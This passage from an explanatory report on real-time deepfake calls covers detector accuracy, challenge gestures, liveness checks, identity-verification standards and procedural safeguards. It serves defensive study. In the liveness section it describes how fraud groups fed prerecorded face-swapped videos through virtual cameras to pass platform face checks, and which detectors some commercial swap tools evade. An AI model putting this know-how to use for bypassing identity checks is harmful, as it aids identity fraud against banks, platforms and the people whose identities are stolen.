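| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The best commercial detectors scored 0.79 on video and 0.93 on audio. The audio score may be too high, because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. Training on recent examples closed much of the gap. After training on 60% of the new videos, GenConViT scored 0.82 on the rest, about the same as the best commercial detector.

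These clips were not calls. Many were harder than average, since users tended to submit what they couldn't judge themselves, and some contained altered mouths or wholly generated scenes instead of face swaps. Postiglione and colleagues' home videos, all of them face swaps, are a newer and closer test. The researchers ran 95 detectors on the same videos people had judged. Average accuracy was 61% on the YouTube collection and 54% on the home videos, where guessing would give 50%. One detector, Capsule, got 56% of the YouTube collection right after training on older fakes and 88% after training on other videos from the same collection. This retrained version got only 55% of the home videos right, apparently because it had learned the features of the YouTube collection more than those of face swaps.

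To save bandwidth, calling software compresses the call, discarding fine detail that contains many of the traces of a fake. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, tested three detectors on older fakes and found that AUC was 0.13 to 0.22 lower on heavily compressed copies than on lightly compressed ones. The average drop was smaller in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a test with 22 ways of making fakes, at 2.2% for moderate compression and 7.5% for strong compression. Some of its detectors were already close to guessing, so their scores had less room to fall. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark from the identity verification company Sumsub in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. In a call, quality also varies from moment to moment with the network.

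The one reported result for Haotian AI, the live face-swapping program sold to scammers, is that the detector Xception classified nearly all of its samples as real. It comes from Huxiu's *崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese article about scam software, which puts Xception's usual accuracy at 89.1%. The article doesn't state who ran the test or how many samples they used, and it lists 404 Media's investigation as only one of three references. Xception is also an older network, so a newer detector might do better. Still, the result is plausible because Haotian AI contains InSwapper, and Postiglione and colleagues' detectors did badly on a set made partly with InSwapper.

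### Two detectors designed for calls

Kohler and colleagues use the fact that on a live call, unlike in a recorded clip, the defender knows what picture the caller is watching. People look at the other person's face more when listening than when speaking, and their eyes help to signal whose turn it is to talk. The researchers' software estimates the direction of the caller's gaze and where it meets the screen, then measures the distance and direction from that spot to six points on the other person's face. A neural network receives about a minute of these measurements, along with who was speaking, and classifies the caller as real or fake.

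To test this, a researcher held conversations of about 11 minutes with each of 47 volunteers. The team then used DeepFaceLive and FaceShifter to make fake versions of the volunteers' videos. The detector's accuracy averaged 82%. In separate tests, it reached 99% on FaceShifter, whose fakes were visibly worse, but only 73% on DeepFaceLive, which an impostor would be more likely to choose.

The volunteers in the fake videos were having a real conversation and looking where people normally look. The detector must therefore be picking up distortions that the swap added to their gaze, not the behaviour of an impostor. DeepFaceLive made their apparent gaze more scattered than in the original videos, while FaceShifter made it less varied. A generator that reproduced the eyes more accurately would leave fewer of these distortions to detect.

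The gaze detector also has practical problems. Its gaze estimate was off by an average of 42 mm, and slight glare on glasses made it very inaccurate. On the computer the researchers used, estimating gaze took 90 seconds per minute of video, too slow for a live call. They also had to write their own calling program to record what each person saw, because an ordinary call doesn't reveal where the caller has placed the window on the screen. Kohler and colleagues warn that the detector could mistake people with a squint, or with social differences that affect eye contact, for deepfakes.

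Fraunhofer's system, announced in August 2026, uses machine learning to analyse both picture and sound, and displays a running estimate of how likely the call is to be fake. To prepare it for real calls, Martin Steinebach's team trained it on material with added compression, changes in quality and blur filters. The audio training data included about 19,000 genuine and 160,000 fake recordings. The software runs on a laptop with a modern graphics card and 12 GB of graphics memory, so users don't have to send confidential meetings to an outside server.

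Steinebach says making the deepfakes was almost harder than detecting them. But Fraunhofer's announcement includes no accuracy figure, and the system is still a proof of concept. The researchers hope to test it with companies and suggest providers such as Zoom or Microsoft Teams could build it into their software.

### Whether to run a detector during calls

A company can use a passive detector without making a client perform a test. The detector can also run for the whole call, whereas a check at the start misses a caller who turns on the swap later. Software also makes different mistakes from people. When Postiglione and colleagues pooled the verdicts on each video, the people's most confident errors were mostly fakes they had accepted as real, while the software's were real videos it had flagged as fake.

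Combining people and software raised accuracy on the YouTube collection from 89% for the pooled human verdicts to 94%. On the home videos, accuracy was 93% for pooled human verdicts alone and 92% with software added, although the combination removed the last few confident errors. Most of the improvement there came from pooling the verdicts of about six people per video, since individuals were right only 78% of the time. Someone with doubts about a caller might gain more from inviting a few colleagues to watch than from installing a detector.

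Frankovits and Mirsky predicted in 2023 that detection methods relying only on flaws in the content would stop working within a few years, because developers can train generators to remove them. The poor results on recent videos fit this prediction, but speech detection has held up better. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time in 2026, compared with 95.5% for the detector in the 2021 game. The 2026 detector did worst, at about 84%, on two of the newer families of speech generator. Detectors can apparently keep up for a while if their makers keep adding new fakes to the training data.

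If a call is end-to-end encrypted, the provider's servers can't decrypt the video, so a detector has to run on a participant's own device. This protects the content of the meeting, but the software still analyses the other callers' faces and voices. Fraunhofer notes that it is still unclear whether those callers would have to consent.

False alarms may be the hardest problem in daily use. Bad connections and blur filters are common and live swaps are presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate detector could flag more genuine callers than fake ones. People may then learn to ignore it. Frankovits and Mirsky write that an employee may carry on despite a warning if the caller appears to be an angry boss and the software might be wrong. Fraunhofer's researchers expect users to respond to a warning by asking the caller specific questions or calling back through another channel.

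## Can a challenge or a liveness check expose a live swap?

A challenge can expose a live swap if it makes the software produce an error, but a caller who simply complies has proved little, because the software copies the driver's movements. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a paper on corporate security, suggests asking callers to turn their heads or blink at random intervals, which would catch someone playing a prepared video but not a driver, who can do both. A wide head turn may still be worth requesting because profiles are hard to generate, but someone has to examine the picture, not just confirm that the head moved.

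### From reading aloud to shaking the phone

An earlier system, rtCAPTCHA, asked callers to read a text aloud and compared their face and voice with those of a registered user. Its designers assumed that nobody could fake the answer quickly enough. Yasur and colleagues point out that an impostor can now read the text through voice conversion software.

Mirsky (2022), in *DF-Captcha*, proposed asking callers to do things that generators handle badly, such as folding an ear, pressing on the nose or dropping an object. For voices, he suggested humming, whistling or clearing the throat. A generator trained on people talking to a camera has few examples of these to learn from. Mirsky argued that defenders would stay ahead because adding a new request is much easier than training a generator to handle it. His preliminary evidence was screenshots from one program that animated a single photograph.

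D-CAPTCHA, which Yasur and colleagues published a few months later, applied the idea mainly to voices. Its detector was right 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the task the caller was given, compared with 71% when the caller was given no task. It also checks that the caller performed the task in time and that the same person was speaking before and during it. Otherwise an impostor could ignore the task or briefly switch off the swap. GOTCHA, a later test on video, used recordings of 47 people and face-swapping software from around 2022.

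Other researchers have tested checks that need no action from the caller. *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) describes a test that briefly displays a shape on the caller's screen and looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. A real cornea reflects the screen, but a generator draws eyes without any information about what the screen shows. In recordings of two people on Zoom, the real eyes reflected the shape, while fakes made with DeepFaceLive and another program showed almost no match.

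The reflection is tiny. Guo and colleagues estimate its width in pixels as

(h × r × f × M) / (w × d × (d − f)),

where h is the height of the shape, r the radius of the eyeball, f the focal length, M the number of pixel rows, w the height of the camera's sensor and d the distance to the screen. With a 14.5 cm shape, a typical laptop camera and a caller 30 cm away, the result is about 16 pixels. At 60 cm, a more natural distance for a call, it falls to about 4, which leaves very little to recognise after compression. Their unoptimised program also needed four seconds per frame.

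*Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) describes SFake, a system that detects face swaps by vibrating the caller's phone in a chosen pattern. The vibration moves the camera by about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, which slightly blurs the picture. The sharpness of the face follows the pattern in genuine video, but largely fails to when the face is generated. In tests with 15 people and eight phones, SFake was right at least 95% of the time against each of five face-swapping programs.

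Those phones stood on a holder 20 cm from the face. Accuracy fell to 58% when someone held the phone by hand, but software that followed the outline of the face raised it to 92%. Accuracy also dropped sharply below a resolution of 1920 × 1080 pixels. SFake needs control of the phone that is filming, so it would not work against an impostor calling from a desktop computer.

### Testing ordinary requests on live swaps

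In October 2026, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology reported a test of simple gestures against current face-swapping software. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions: 36 as themselves, 36 with DeepFaceLive and 36 with FaceFusion. The swaps imitated 24 people, whom the researchers matched to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group because a mismatch often spoils a swap.

In each session, the participant sat still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order. The researchers scored the video with UCF, a passive detector that had not been trained on either program. Its AUC was 0.878 when the face was still and 0.988 when they averaged its scores over all the gestures.

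Part of that gain may come from having more video. The researchers compared one short still segment with several gestures, and they ran no equally long session in which the caller sat still. No single kind of gesture came close to 0.988:

| Request | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
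| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combine two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect than sitting still did. This counts against the popular advice to ask a suspicious caller to put a hand in front of their face. However, the result could be due to chance, because it was the only one of eight comparisons with the still baseline whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. FaceFusion's occlusion mask is a likely explanation, but the researchers didn't test its effect separately.

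Attack sessions were also slower. When sessions were compared within each volunteer, the median difference was 1.0 second per gesture, ranging from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds across the six volunteers. Timing alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. It worked best, with an AUC of 0.800, when the caller covered part of the face, which was the request that helped the picture detector least against FaceFusion. The delay includes generating the swap and passing it through the virtual camera, and it would change with faster hardware or a slow connection. The researchers left out sessions that timed out and kept no count of them.

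All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and sat in diffuse daylight, and every session ran on the same powerful computer. The results support testing several gestures together, but they are too limited to show which gesture is best.

### What the error rates mean in daily use

The full Brno system, which combined two detectors with checks on the gestures, accepted 2.8% of attacks and rejected 11.1% of genuine users. Suppose that a company runs it on 100,000 calls and that 10 of them are attacks:

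- attacks caught: 10 × (1 − 0.028) ≈ 9.7
- genuine callers flagged: 99,990 × 0.111 ≈ 11,100

At the assumed attack rate, only about one alarm in 1,140 would be real. If one call in ten were an attack, the system would catch about 9,700 attacks and flag about 10,000 genuine callers, so roughly half the alarms would be real. This is a good reason to save challenges for calls that already look suspicious, as Mirsky's design does. It tests callers who are new, behave oddly or make a request that the other person wants to verify.

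The error rates are uncertain because they correspond to only 2 of 72 attack sessions and 4 of 36 genuine ones. Even if the sessions were independent, 4 errors in 36 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 26%. Even at 3%, the company would flag about 3,000 genuine callers.

### Liveness checks and injected video

Banks and online platforms often ask a new customer to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or a short video. A liveness check is meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Checks built for presentation attacks look for traces of a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. Injected video bypasses the camera, so it has no glare or screen edge to detect. If the check also requires a predictable movement, even a recorded fake can supply it.

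Hong Kong's first detected face-swap fraud involved real-time selfie checks. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that between September 2022 and July 2023, a group used at least eight stolen identity cards to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications. Four applications succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000. At least 20 of the applications used face swaps to get past the selfie checks, according to the South China Morning Post, and Fox News reports that one of these produced a loan, worth about US$8,937. An application can fail for many reasons, so one loan doesn't mean that only one swap passed the selfie check. The case is evidence that a swap can defeat a selfie check, though not necessarily by injection.

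The evidence of injection is much clearer in a case from Jiaozhou, in China's Shandong province. Xinhua's *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026), an investigation by the state news agency, describes a group that bought people's names, identity numbers and photographs and turned the photographs into videos of blinking and head-shaking. When a social media or video platform asked for a face check, a virtual camera supplied the video in place of the phone's camera feed. Police arrested 14 people and seized more than 50,000 videos. The group had sold over 80,000 verified accounts, and the buyers used many of them to advertise gambling and pornography.

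荔枝新闻's *8人用AI伪造人脸识别视频获刑 AI伪造人脸注册交友账号20元起卖* (2026) reports that a court later sentenced eight people to between eight months and five years in prison, in what appears to be the same case. One suspect estimated the pass rate at 50% to 60%. Even a much lower rate would be a serious failure for a check that people can attempt in bulk. These were recorded fakes, and they worked because the platforms asked for movements that the group could prepare in advance. CCTV's *AI换脸诈骗男网友13万元* (2026) describes a similar case from Hangzhou, in which two men used face-swapped video and a virtual camera to enter nearly 30 shopping accounts.

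Criminals can also alter the identity document instead of the live face. The South China Morning Post reported that a later Hong Kong group allegedly blended its members' features into the photographs on lost identity cards, then uploaded the altered cards with selfies. A liveness check is unlikely to detect this if the selfie shows a real person, because the alteration is in the document.

### Rules, standards and trusted devices

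*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets requirements for services that verify people's identities for federal agencies. The binding chapter, *Identity Proofing Requirements*, treats the two kinds of attack separately. A remote face check must let through fewer than 7% of presentation attacks in a standard test. The service must also use technical measures, such as detecting virtual cameras or modified phones, to establish that a genuine camera produced the video, and it must analyse the video for signs of forgery.

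When staff conduct the check by video, NIST requires random requests, such as moving an object between the camera and the face. This is close to the gesture that was least effective at exposing FaceFusion in Brno. But NIST doesn't prescribe a particular request, and it tells services to train staff to notice delays, which that gesture made easier to see. It also acknowledges that liveness checks can't stop every injection attack.

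Europe has a technical specification for testing injection attack detection, CEN/TS 18099. It covers attacks that bypass the camera and checks whether the system still accepts genuine users, but excludes presentation attacks, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. A buyer therefore also needs results from a presentation attack test. In July 2026, Biometric Update described CEN/TS 18099 as the only formal specification of its kind in operation. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development, and an expert quoted in Biometric Update in February expected it to take almost two more years to mature.

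The system in *Virtual camera detection* (2025) detects virtual cameras without using visual cues from the video, so a better generator would not help an impostor evade it. In device attestation, which NIST recommends but doesn't require, protected hardware in a phone signs a statement about the phone's software, using a key from the manufacturer and a fresh number from the verifier. The verifier can then reject a phone that someone has modified to replace the camera's picture. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a demonstration of such a replacement on a modified Android phone, and proposes checking a phone's motion sensors while the customer takes a selfie.

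A bank could also check which camera recorded the video. The pixels in every sensor differ slightly in sensitivity and leave a faint noise pattern that can identify the camera. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), deepfakes passed a simple check for blinking and eye movement but failed this camera test. The researchers used only three cameras and assumed that the attacker had no access to them. A bank using the method would need a sample from each customer's camera and a new one whenever the customer changed phones.

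None of these measures proves that the scene in front of a genuine camera is real, so a verifier still has to look for masks and screens. They also suit a bank's own app better than an ordinary video call, where many people use virtual cameras for harmless effects and a company can't easily demand attestation from every client's laptop.

### Checks that don't depend on the picture

Second-channel verification means confirming a request through a contact method already known to be genuine, such as calling a stored number. The Hong Kong Government lists a phone call among the ways to verify a request for money. The Arup employee checked with the head office only after sending the money, and checking before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. Such a check would also have exposed the false chief financial officers in the other Hong Kong case and in Singapore, since the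 companies presumably knew how to reach the real ones.

Calling back takes a few minutes if the other person is available, but can take much longer across time zones. Fraudsters discourage it by insisting on secrecy, as they did when impersonating Singapore's prime minister, so employers should make clear that staff can always call back, even about confidential matters. In FaceStealer, the hackers control the contact's messaging account, so a message sent there would reach them. A phone call would work, but few people would think to make one about a microphone fault. Victims of romance scams have a harder problem, because their only contact details for the supposed partner came from the scammer.

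Identity services can also use a second channel. NIST requires them to notify applicants after a successful check, usually at a validated postal address or phone number. People whose cards the Hong Kong loan group had stolen might have learned of the new accounts this way. But the group also submitted false proofs of address, so the notice would have helped only if the lender had taken the address from an independent record.

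Two-person approval requires a second employee to authorise a large payment. It could have interrupted the Arup transfers and both of the other company frauds if the second person had checked the request independently. A second person who joins the same fake meeting, or relies on a colleague's description of it, adds little protection. The rule also slows legitimate payments, and it doesn't protect private individuals or people persuaded to install malicious software.

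A code word agreed in advance tests whether the caller knows something that a copied face and voice can't supply. One shared between Arup's finance staff and its executives could have exposed the false meeting, especially because the meeting was a recording and couldn't answer. Families can use one too, at almost no cost. But people forget code words, and anyone who takes over an account can read a word sent through it. A victim who says the word first gives it away. Questions about shared experiences need no preparation, but an impostor may have researched the answers.

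If a company requires staff to sign in to meetings with their work accounts, an outsider who looks like the chief financial officer will appear as a guest. The guest label could have warned the employees in the Arup and Singapore company cases, if they had known to distrust an executive who joined from outside. The sign-in rule doesn't help against a stolen account or FaceStealer's copied meeting sites. It also doesn't help identify impostors on calls with clients and officials, because the real ones are outside the company's directory and would appear as guests too.

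Employers can meet a new remote worker in person, inspect an identity document and hand over the laptop directly before giving the worker access to their systems. This would have made things difficult for the North Korean worker whom KnowBe4 hired. It requires travel and time, and may exclude good applicants who live far away. A stand-in could still attend the meeting, collect the laptop and pass it on, so the employer also has to check later that the person doing the work is the one it met.
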